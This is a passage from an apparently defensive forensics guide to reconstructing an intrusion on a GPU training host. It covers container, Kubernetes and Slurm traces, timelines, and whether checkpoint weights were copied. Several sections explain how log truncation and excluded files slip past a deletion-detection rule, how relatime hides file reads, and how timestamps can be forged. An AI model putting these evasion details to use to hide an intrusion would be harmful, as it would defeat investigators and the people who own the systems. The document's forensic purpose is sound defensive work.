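### From image pull to removal

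A Docker container with its layers in overlay2 typically leaves these traces:

| Stage | Written | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Image pulled | Unpacked layers, the image's configuration and its name | Temporary downloads |
| Container created | An ID, the settings files config.v2.json and hostconfig.json, and an empty writable layer | Nothing |
| Started | A log file, runtime state under /run, and new versions of the settings files | Earlier versions of the settings files |
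| Stopped | Exit code and finish time in config.v2.json | Processes, mounts and the state under /run |
| Removed | New modification times on the parent directories | Settings files, log file and writable layer |

Stopping a container destroys much less than removing it. Alfaro March (2024), in *Forensic Readiness in Container Environments*, warns that Docker deletes all of a container's contents at the end of its life and recommends saving logs to a volume, a storage area that outlasts the container. This is good advice for administrators, but investigators may still be able to recover some of the deleted contents.

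containerd handles images slightly differently. It first puts the compressed layers in a content store and then unpacks them into directories called snapshots, as containerd's description of the process shows. By default it keeps both, so a damaged layer may have an intact compressed copy.

containerd also numbers its snapshots from a counter. If /var/lib/containerd contains snapshots 211 and 213 but not 212, there was probably once another layer or container, created between the two. Routine removal leaves the same gap, so this dates a container better than it proves an intrusion.

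When containerd deletes a container's record from meta.db, the old text may stay in the file. The database writes each change to a new copy of the page and marks the old page as free, but the old contents remain until it reuses the space. The record includes the full configuration containerd gives to runc, including the command line, environment variables and mounts. Docker also registers its running containers with containerd, so meta.db is worth searching on g17, although the database may reuse the page as soon as someone starts another container.

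### What remains of g17's container

Suppose that root did start the container with the Docker command above, and that Docker keeps its layers in overlay2 on the ext4 root disk.

The quickest source is the Docker service itself, which remembers its last 256 events. The investigators have to ask for them before the power cut:

`docker events --since 2026-03-03T02:10:00Z --until 2026-03-03T02:50:00Z`

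If the events are still there, they give the container's ID, its image and the exact times it started, stopped and was removed. They do not normally include the host directory behind /ckpt. One short-lived container produces about six events, so roughly 40 later containers would push these events out. Health checks, which Docker runs inside some containers to see whether they still work, fill the list faster. Each check adds three events, so one every 30 seconds would replace the whole list in about 43 minutes. Restarting Docker empties the list.

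The settings files are the best source for the mounted directory. hostconfig.json starts like this:

`{"Binds":["/data/ckpt:/ckpt"],"ContainerIDFile":"",...`

config.v2.json contains the ID, the command, the image, the mounts and the start time. Each file normally fits in one 4,096-byte block. Docker replaces both files whenever the container's state changes, so several old versions may be in free space. If three copies each had an independent 75% chance of surviving until 09:30, there would be a 98% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.25³). The real chance is lower because losses tend to cluster, and continuous discard would leave almost none.

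This command searches the extracted free blocks for the mount:

`strings -a -t d /evidence/free.raw | grep -F '/data/ckpt:/ckpt'`

Root's shell history may also contain the text being searched for, so investigators have to check what surrounds each match. Docker's default log format makes deleted output easy to recognise, because every line is a JSON record that ends with a field such as `"time":"2026-03-03T02:14:09.551208113Z"`. But the log contains only what the container's programs printed.

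| Question | Best sources on g17 | Likely state at 09:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Which image? | Docker's image store and event list | Image intact unless someone removed it |
| What command line? | Root's shell history, freed settings files | Good chance if the shell exited normally |
| Which directory did it mount? | Root's shell history, freed settings files, unused pages of meta.db | Good chance from the history, otherwise uncertain |
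| When did it start and end? | Event list, freed settings files | Depends on later container activity |
| What did its programs print? | Freed blocks of the log file | Partly recoverable at best |
| What files did it create? | Freed blocks of the writable layer | Small text files more likely than large ones |
| What was in its memory? | Memory image | Mostly gone |

The image's configuration contains the default command and usually the steps that built it. Files in a layer normally keep their modification times from the build, but the layer's directory has a creation time on g17's disk. If that time is 02:13 on 3 March, someone probably pulled the image for the intrusion, whereas a time from January means the intruder probably used an image that was already there. Anyone who can use Docker can give the name train:v3 to a different image, so the investigators should compare the image's ID,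 a hash of its configuration, with the one in the cluster's registry.

The modification time of /var/lib/docker/containers would still be 02:41 if nobody has created or removed a container since then. On a busy host, a later container will have overwritten that time, but the file-system journal may contain an older copy of the directory's inode.

systemd normally logs a message when a Docker container ends, naming a unit that contains the container's ID. On g17 that message went into the deleted systemd journal file and the deleted text logs, so recovering either of them could supply the ID.

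### Offline tools and published recovery tests

Docker Explorer reads a copied Docker directory without running Docker. OSDFIR's *Container Forensics with Docker Explorer* (2021) uses it to list each container's ID, image and writable layer, and then mount all the layers as one file system. Google's *Docker Explorer* page refers readers to another tool for containerd. Google's *Container Explorer* (2022) describes a tool that reads containers, images and snapshots from both Docker and containerd. OSDFIR's *Investigating a GKE Container* (2022) describes an investigation of a containerd host on Google's managed Kubernetes service.

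These tools are most useful for containers that still exist. docker-forensics-toolkit can also carve a disk image for deleted container settings and logs, but its command for mounting a container supports only overlay2.

Even a stopped container can defeat the tools. Compass Security describes a case in which Docker Explorer failed to mount the stopped containers and another toolkit did not find them, so the investigators read the settings files in /var/lib/docker by hand. With overlay2, they can also mount the layers by hand:

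`mount -t overlay overlay -o ro,lowerdir=writable:layer3:layer2:layer1 /mnt/container`

The four names stand for directories in the image, with the topmost layer first. The command lists the writable layer as another lower layer, so the kernel cannot write to it.

There is little published evidence on how much investigators can recover after a container is removed. In *A Forensic Study of Artifact Persistence in Containerd-Based Kubernetes Workloads*, Alharbi (2026) simulated attacks modelled on TeamTNT and then ended the containers in seven ways. Each test included two memory captures and a text search of the disk. Investigators could repeat these tests on a spare host with the same runtime and settings as the one they are examining, which would be more informative than a general recovery rate.

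In the forum thread *Recovering data from a docker bind mount*, a user who had lost a database on an ext4 server used the recovery program TestDisk to find many deleted containers under /var/lib/docker/overlay2, including several versions of the database container. TestDisk did not find the database files, which were in a mounted host directory. This is one person's experience, and the recovery of the containers is surprising because ext4 clears a deleted file's list of blocks. The host directory still needs a separate search, because its files were never in the writable layer.

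### Kubernetes pods, logs and automatic clean-up

Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and a service called the kubelet manages them on each host. Every pod has a directory under /var/lib/kubelet/pods with its mounted volumes and some small files. Container output goes to /var/log/pods. Each path there includes the pod's name and unique ID, which helps match a log to records from the control plane, the servers that run the cluster. The directory /var/log/containers, named as the log directory in Kubernetes' *package kubelet*, normally contains links to the logs in /var/log/pods.

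By default, the kubelet starts a new log file when the current one reaches 10 MiB and keeps five files per container, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)*. It would therefore keep less than a minute of output from a container that prints 1 MiB per second. The files normally disappear when someone deletes the pod.

The kubelet also records the devices assigned to each pod in a file called kubelet_internal_checkpoint, according to Kubernetes' *Local Files And Paths Used By The Kubelet*. On a training host, this file can show which pod had which GPUs. Since version 1.35, the kubelet has also kept records of image pulls by default, under /var/lib/kubelet/image_manager. These include details of the credentials the kubelet used, so they could link an unusual image to a particular account. Neither source would cover a container that root started directly with Docker.

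Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes an automatic clean-up in which the kubelet checks for unused containers every minute and unused images every five minutes. By default, it keeps at most one dead container per pod. It removes a deleted pod's containers once they reach a minimum age, which is normally zero. Investigators should therefore ask administrators not to delete a suspicious pod, even if it has already finished.

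The kubelet normally starts deleting unused images when the disk is 85% full and stops at 80%, which is about 109 GB and 102 GB on a 128 GB disk. It deletes the images that have gone unused for longest first, so an image from last night's intrusion should be among the last to go. Administrators can also set a maximum age for unused images, but this was off by default in 2024, according to an issue on the Kubernetes project's tracker. The kubelet cleans up only containers it manages, so it would have left g17's Docker container alone.

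The control plane stores the reason for a container's last exit, but the next exit replaces it, so frequent restarts can erase this record sooner. *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (2026) estimates that the record lasts about 90 seconds in practice. It can last longer after repeated crashes, because the kubelet then waits up to five minutes between restarts. The control plane's event records last an hour by default, so on a host like g17 they would have expired long before 09:30.

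### Checkpointing a running container

The kubelet can save the state of a running container to a file, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint contains all the memory of the container's processes and the files they have changed. The container keeps running and shows no sign of being copied. The function has been in beta and on by default since Kubernetes 1.30, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*.

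A checkpoint request passes from the kubelet to the runtime, then to runc, and finally to CRIU, a program that saves running processes to disk. The runtime must support checkpointing, which requires at least CRI-O 1.25 or containerd 2.0, according to the Russian container security company Luntry (2025).

Container checkpointing has serious limits on a training host. Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-2008*, warns that it may fail for containers with access to a GPU or to InfiniBand, a fast network common in training clusters. The proposal says that only AMD's GPUs have the necessary CRIU plugin. CRIU has since added one for NVIDIA's, but it depends on the driver, and I would not count on it for a job that spans several GPUs and hosts.

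Large checkpoints are also a problem. The default time limit is two minutes, so saving a container that uses 500 GB of memory would require a disk that can write about 4.2 GB per second, though investigators can set a longer limit. The kubelet saves the archive to /var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints, normally on the system disk, where 500 GB of new data could overwrite most of the freed blocks. Investigators can avoid this by first mounting another disk at that path. The kubelet never deletes old archives, so investigators may also find one that an administrator made earlier for another reason.

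The current function saves one container at a time. Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* proposes saving and restoring whole pods.

A checkpoint is useful only if someone makes it before the container ends. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) tested what happens when an automatic defence kills a suspicious container. The planted evidence was lost in all 1,000 trials when the capture and the kill began together, but survived in all 1,000 when the kill waited for the capture to finish. In a separate comparison, waiting delayed the kill by 0.14 seconds and saved about 10 MB per event, though the delay would be far longer for a large training container.

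Srinivasan and Paramadilok also tested regular snapshots, which recovered long-lived evidence in all 200 trials but always missed evidence that existed only briefly. None of this would have helped on g17, because the intruder removed the container, and a defence can delay only a kill command that it issues itself.

### Enroot, Pyxis and Apptainer

Many Slurm clusters run jobs without Docker or Kubernetes. NVIDIA's Enroot unpacks a container image into an ordinary directory, and the Pyxis plugin lets Slurm start jobs in Enroot containers.

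By default, Enroot keeps unpacked containers in ~/.local/share/enroot and downloaded layers in ~/.cache/enroot. Administrators often move both to a local scratch disk or to memory. Enroot has no separate writable layer, so investigators have to compare the unpacked container with the original image to see what changed. Pyxis normally deletes an unnamed container when its job step ends, but the cached layers may remain. Pyxis can also write the image's name to the job's error output, which usually goes to a file on shared storage.

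Apptainer, formerly called Singularity, runs a container from a single read-only image file. Downloaded images stay in .apptainer/cache in the user's home directory until someone clears the cache. Apptainer normally gives the container access to the user's home directory on the host, so commands typed in the container's bash shell may end up in the user's .bash_history file. Files that programs save in the home directory also remain after the container exits.

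Enroot and Apptainer can start a container without a background service, so when someone runs them in an SSH session, the container's processes keep that session's login UID. This makes audit records much easier to follow than with Docker. Batch jobs usually lose this advantage because Slurm's own service starts the processes.

### Slurm's job scripts and accounting records

When Slurm starts a batch job, the slurmd service on the host saves a copy of the job script. On many hosts the path looks like /var/spool/slurmd/job48213/slurm_script. The service deletes the copy when the job ends, so investigators may have to search free disk space for it. Most job scripts contain lines that begin with #SBATCH, which makes them easy to recognise.

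slurmd's log, often in /var/log/slurm, records each job that the host started:

`[2026-03-03T01:20:14.118] Launching batch job 48213 for UID 1042`

The time is normally in the host's local time zone. If the intruder deleted this log with the others, slurmd may still have it open.

The more durable records are on other servers:

| Record | Usual location | What it could add for g17 |
|---|---|---|
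| Slurm accounting database | A separate database server | Which jobs ran on g17, for which accounts, and when |
| Slurm job scripts | The same database, if an administrator turned on script storage | The full script of a finished job |
| Kubernetes audit log | The control plane, if enabled | Who created a pod or opened a shell in one |
| Registry access log | The server that supplies images | When g17 downloaded an image |

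This command lists the Slurm jobs that ran on g17 around the time of the intrusion:

`sacct -a -N g17 -S 2026-03-03T01:50 -E 2026-03-03T02:50 -o jobid,user,start,end,submitline`

sacct also uses local time. If script storage was on, `sacct -j 48213 --batch-script` prints the script of the example job.

If root started a container by hand at 02:14, the job scheduler Slurm would have no record of it. When investigators recover Docker data for a container that has no matching Slurm job, someone probably bypassed the scheduler. Administrators also do this when they test a host, so investigators should ask whether anyone had planned maintenance for that night.

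## Combining the traces into a timeline and judging what they prove

The investigators now have records from g17 in a dozen formats. Some are complete, some come from free disk blocks, and some have no timestamp. A timeline puts them in order, but it can also make weak evidence look strong, because a guess and a kernel record each get one line.

### Putting every record on one clock

Each record gets its own row, with the time in UTC, the program that wrote it, where and how the investigators recovered it, and its original text, including the time as the program stored it. The login might look like this:

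`2026-03-03T02:10:00.418Z | sshd | deleted auth.log, copied through /proc | 2026-03-03T02:10:00.418207+00:00 ... Accepted publickey for svc-train`

Most of the binary formats on g17 count time from the start of 1970 in UTC, but Slurm's logs normally use local time, so investigators have to know which convention a program uses before they can convert its timestamps. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) describes an extreme case, a portable radio whose firmware moved the date forward by one day at every start. The radio's last file was timestamped 09:33:42, but the examiners had finished copying its storage at 08:42:28 UTC. Its clock was therefore at least 51 minutes ahead of UTC, which fits Turkish local time.

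The host's clock may also have been wrong. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) recommends looking for time anchors, traces that contain both the machine's own time and a time from a reliable outside clock. The outside time minus the machine's time gives the clock's error. Many clusters already collect such anchors through Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system that regularly fetches measurements from each host, normally including the host's clock reading. If the monitoring server stored a reading of 02:10:30.0 from g17 at 02:10:30.2, g17's clock was about 0.2 seconds slow.

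Two good anchors do not prove the clock was right between them, because someone could have changed it and changed it back. On g17, the systemd journal's monotonic times help rule this out.

Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, point out that timestamps from two hosts guarantee the order of two events only if they differ by more than the two clocks' maximum errors combined. Suppose a record on the source host is from 02:09:59.7 and g17's login line is from 02:10:00.4. If each clock could be wrong by half a second, the 0.7-second difference is too small to show which came first. Clock errors can also be larger. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, of which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

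Some records have an order but no timestamp. Dreier, Vanini and colleagues (2024) keep a separate timeline for each kind of ordering, such as sequence numbers or line positions, and then connect the timelines. A command without a timestamp therefore gets a range of possible times. Each gap gets its own row, with its start, end and number of missing records.

The investigators then test each claim against a source that a different program wrote. The login line in auth.log and its copy in the systemd journal come from the same sshd message, so they count as one source. The lastlog file is separate, but sshd writes it too. The entry in user-1042.journal that shows svc-train's service manager starting is better support for the login, because systemd logged it.

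### The completed timeline for g17

Suppose rsyslog still had the deleted auth.log open, root's shell exited normally, and few containers have started since 02:41, so Docker's event list still covers the night. A search of free blocks also found one old copy of the container's settings. The missing journal file and the emptied audit records cannot be recovered.

| Time (UTC) | Observed | Inferred | Rival explanation |
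|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | auth.log and lastlog show a login by svc-train from another cluster host; user-1042.journal shows its service manager starting | Someone used svc-train's key to open a terminal session | An administrator was doing legitimate work |
| 02:12 | auth.log shows svc-train opening a root session | The session became root | The account had permission to do this |
| 02:14 | Docker's event list shows a container starting from train:v3; root's history and the settings fragment contain the mount `/data/ckpt:/ckpt` | The root session gave the container access to checkpoints | Someone else with root started it |
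| 02:14 to 02:41 | No surviving record of files read or data sent | The container could have copied checkpoints | It copied all of them, some or none |
| 02:41 | The event list shows the container's removal; root's history contains the command | The same person removed it | Someone was tidying up after a test |
| 02:47 | The file-system journal shows the text logs losing their names; wtmp and audit.log are cut short; 3,120 systemd journal entries are missing; root's history ends with commands that delete logs | Someone cleared the records of the previous hour | An administrator deleted them by hand |
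| 02:49 | The first record in the emptied wtmp ends a session on pts/1; root's history file has the same modification time | The intruder logged out | Another session had reused the terminal name |
| 02:49 to 09:30 | The deleted auth.log, still growing, shows no new login by svc-train | The account did not return through normal SSH | A backdoor gave access without a log entry |

For the 02:14 row, root's history shows that a root shell ran the Docker command, but not which account had opened that shell. An audit record with the login UID would have identified the account. Without one, the investigators can check auth.log for any other root session open at 02:14. If it shows none, the shell most likely came from svc-train's session, though a root session from days earlier could still have been open.

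*Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) recommends weighing the observations against each competing hypothesis instead of looking only for support for one. If an administrator was doing maintenance, there should be a work ticket or a colleague who remembers it, and the login should come from a machine that administrators normally use. The administrator would also have had little reason to empty wtmp.

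Casey's C-Scale rates the evidence for a hypothesis from C0, which contradicts known facts, to C6, which is tamper-proof and beyond question. C2 means a single source that is not hard to tamper with, and C4 requires several independent sources that are much harder to tamper with. Based on g17's files alone, the evidence for the 02:10 login probably rates C3, because the intruder had root for hours afterwards and could have altered all of them. A matching record on a separate log server could raise it to C4.

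### How much weight each source can bear

The durations below assume common default settings, and a busy host can shorten them greatly.

| Source | What it can show | How long it usually lasts | How it could be false | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text logs | Logins, root sessions, service errors | About a month on Ubuntu | Local programs can send false messages; root can edit the file | The systemd journal's trusted fields; a log server's copy |
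| Systemd journal | The same events, with the sending program and login UID | Days to weeks | Root can forge entries or replace a file | Seals from before the intrusion; matching user files |
| Audit records | Programs started and files opened, if rules cover them | Minutes to weeks | Root can edit the file or change the rules | Forwarded copies; serial numbers |
| wtmp and lastlog | Terminal logins and their source | wtmp a month or more; lastlog until the next login | Root can remove or change records | Records on the source host |
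| Shell history | Commands that someone typed | Until newer commands fill the file | The user can edit it; a listed command may have failed | Traces of the command's effects |
| Inodes and file-system journal | When files changed, shrank or disappeared | Inodes until reuse; the journal for minutes to a day | The clock may be wrong; root can edit the disk | A file list from the live host |
| Free blocks | Text of deleted files | Until reuse or discard | The text may come from another date or host | Neighbouring blocks; an old copy of the inode |
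| Container state | Image, command, mounts, start and end | Until removal; Docker's list holds 256 events | Root can edit it; someone can reuse an image name | Registry and scheduler records |
| Memory | Hidden programs, connections, recent commands | Until reuse or power loss | A rootkit can interfere with the capture | Disk image; network records |
| Other machines' records | Logins, jobs, storage access, traffic volumes | Weeks to months, depending on the site | Clocks may differ; the intruder may control that machine too | Records from a further machine |

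*Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) compares sources in more detail, rating each from 1 to 3 on seven factors: visibility to the user, permissions, available editing software, signs of access, encryption, file format, and how the data is organised. It does not add up the scores, because a 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permissions.

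Because the intruder had root on g17, permissions hardly help in deciding which source to trust, but file format still does. If .bash_history conflicts with the systemd journal, the journal is normally the better source because its format is harder to edit.

### Telling deliberate clearing from ordinary gaps

A gap in one log has many possible causes. The pattern across several stores usually narrows them down:

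| Cause | Pattern across sources | On g17 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | One log starts late, and a numbered copy has the earlier entries | No copy covers the missing hour |
| Full disk | Every program writing to that disk fails at about the same time, often with "No space left on device" | The root disk had 300 GB free |
| Rate limit | One noisy service loses messages while others continue | All services lost their messages |
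| Crash | Logs stop together and resume with a new boot ID | The boot ID is the same before and after |
| Administrator's clean-up | Large or old files disappear, often on several hosts | Small and recent files disappeared |

The size and age of the missing files are often the quickest clue to whether someone deleted them to free disk space. An administrator who needs space deletes the largest files. Emptying a wtmp file of 310 records frees only 120 KB, and the missing systemd journal file was the newest one, whereas a cleanup would normally remove the oldest first.

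Truncation alone is weak evidence of an intrusion because logrotate can also cause it. With the copytruncate option, logrotate copies a log and then cuts the original to zero length, so an investigator should look for the copy. /var/lib/logrotate/status lists when logrotate last handled each log.

On g17, the records that several programs kept of the same hour all disappeared within a minute, and the host did not restart. None of the ordinary faults in the table explains this, which leaves a person or a script as the cause. The commands in root's history suggest a person, but only a work ticket or an interview can rule out a careless administrator.

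### What a detection rule would have caught

Elastic's published rule *System Log File Deletion* raises an alert when a program deletes one of 12 Linux log files, including syslog, auth.log, wtmp and lastlog. It runs every five minutes and searches the last nine minutes of events. If g17 had been sending its file events to Elastic's software, the deletion of auth.log at 02:47 should have raised an alert, stored on another machine, by about 02:52, more than six and a half hours before the investigators arrived.

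The rule would have missed much of the clean-up. It matches only deletions, so it would not have detected the intruder truncating wtmp. Its list also omits audit.log and the systemd journal.

False alarms come mostly from programs that handle logs or build containers. An early version of Elastic's rule ignored deletions by gzip, which removes the original file after compressing it. A later version also ignored "executor" and "dockerd", and the newest of the three also ignores podman, another container program, when it deletes lastlog. According to Elastic's guidance, maintenance scripts and backup tools can trigger the rule too. Ordinary log rotation normally doesn't, because logrotate renames auth.log and later deletes a numbered copy that isn't on the rule's list.

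Each exception reduces unwanted alerts but also creates a gap in detection. Most exceptions identify a program only by its name, which is poor proof of what the program was. An investigator can use an alert's timestamp as a precise starting point for the search, but shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the logs are complete.

### Why access times rarely show that someone read a checkpoint

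A file's access time may not show when it was last read, because Linux's default mount option, relatime, skips most updates. Under relatime, a read changes the access time only if the old value is no later than the file's last modification or status change, or is at least a day old (Thierry and Müller, 2022, *A systematic approach to understanding MACB timestamps on Unix-like systems*).

Suppose a job saved a checkpoint at noon on 1 March, another job read it at 15:00 on 2 March, and the intruder read it at 02:20 on 3 March. The second job's read updated the access time, because nobody had read the file since it was saved. The intruder's read did not update it, because the stored access time was later than the last change and only 11 hours and 20 minutes old. At 09:30 the access time would still be 15:00 on 2 March, so it would look as if nobody had read the file that night.

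The same rule can preserve evidence. If the last read before the intrusion had been on the evening of 1 March, the intruder's read would have set the access time to 02:20, and training jobs could then have read the file all morning without changing that time. An access time of 02:20 would mean that a program probably read part of the file while the container was running, but that program could have been a virus scan or a backup.

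Other settings hide even more reads. With noatime, Linux never updates access times. Individual programs can also turn off these updates for files they open, which Micro Focus' *noatime and nodiratime Support for Linux open, mount, nfsmount, and /etc/fstab* describes as a way to back up files without changing their access times. Tiger Computing explains that with lazytime, new times stay in memory until Linux writes the inode for another reason. A power cut could therefore erase the only sign of a read, unless investigators had already listed the files' times on the live host.

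If the checkpoints are on shared storage, the storage server may follow different rules. Reads that g17 served from its own memory may also never reach the storage server.

### What the host can say about copied weights

The timeline for g17 supports the claim that a root session, probably opened through svc-train, started a container that could read /data/ckpt for 27 minutes. The container's image may show which programs were available in it, but nothing in the timeline shows that any of them read a checkpoint or sent one elsewhere.

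Linux normally keeps no record of how many bytes each program sent. The network interface counts total traffic since the host started, but this count is lost when the power goes off. systemd can count traffic for each service or container and log the total when it stops, but this is off by default.

A monitoring server may have better figures. Suppose they show that g17's network connections together sent only 0.4 gigabits per second on average during the container's 27 minutes:

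0.4 gigabits per second × 1,620 seconds ÷ 8 = 81 gigabytes

At most 81 GB could then have left over the network while the container existed. An uncompressed copy of a 2 TB model could not have left in that period, but a smaller model or part of a large one could have. The intruder could also have copied files to the scratch disk and sent them later, so the investigators should make the same calculation for the rest of the night.

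A high figure would also need explaining. In their example of an attack where data leaves a compromised host, Heinzl and Nissl note that the volume of a transfer does not show what it contained. Two terabytes sent from g17 could be a stolen model, a routine backup or a job saving its own checkpoint. Records of the destination would help, as would a storage server's log showing that g17 read the same amount from /data/ckpt just before the transfer. Even a full recording of the network traffic might not reveal the contents, because SSH encrypts them.

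Casey criticises reports that turn "we found none" into "there were none". "No weights left g17" would be an example. It would be more accurate to say that the investigators found no record of a transfer, and that none of the surviving sources on g17 would normally have recorded one.

### When the intruder may have planted records

An intruder with root can add false records as well as delete real ones, for example to blame another account or move an event to a different time. It is easy to add one false line to a text log but much harder to make every related record agree with it.

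*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten master's students had two weeks to make it look as if two events on a running Windows 10 machine, opening an email and downloading some pictures, had happened in the opposite order. They all started with the application's own data, and only a few went on to change deeper records in the file system. One accidentally gave every file the same timestamp. Several left the email alone because its server might have kept a true copy. Students who tried to remove the traces of their tampering found that each step created new ones.

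The experiment was small and did not involve Linux. A skilled intruder with tested tools would probably do better, but would still have to track every copy.

File timestamps on Linux can produce such contradictions. Ordinary commands can set a file's modification time to any date, but Thierry and Müller found that doing so also updates the status change time, which no normal interface can set freely. Root can still set it by editing the file system directly. In tests on ext3 and ext4, SANS found that commands run on the live system kept showing the old values after such an edit until someone remounted the file system. The investigators have both a file list from the live host and a disk image, so they can look for files whose timestamps differ between the two. They first need to exclude files that changed normally between the two copies.

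Some combinations are especially hard to forge consistently:

- a login in auth.log, the start of the user's service manager in the systemd journal, and a matching record on the host the login came from;
- systemd journal entries whose sequence numbers and two clocks fit the entries before and after them, in both the system and user files;
- file times that agree with the order of changes in the file-system journal;
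- a current file that agrees with older copies in free space or backups.

Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger describe how examiners found tampering in the World Anti-Doping Agency's case against its Russian counterpart. The examiners recovered earlier versions of databases from an Ubuntu server and compared them to find deleted and altered rows. They also compared times inside the databases with those in the file system to detect backdating.

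Investigators can also see tampering where there was none. Casey cites a report that stated as fact that a user had backdated a computer. Windows can automatically give a new file the stored times of an older one, which would explain the same observation.

Consistent records don't prove a timeline, because, as Heinzl and Nissl warn, forged times can also be perfectly consistent. Automated detection offers little help, since 28 of the 38 detection papers they audited either assume the recorded evidence is reliable or leave its manipulation out of scope. On g17, the intruder had root from 02:12 and may have kept control until 09:30, so every local record from that period could in principle be false.

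Answering some questions therefore requires evidence from machines the intruder did not control. The source host can help show who was using svc-train's key, unless the intruder had root there as well. The storage server may show which checkpoints g17 read, and the network switches may show where its traffic went. If none of those machines kept records from that night, the investigators cannot determine whether the weights were copied.
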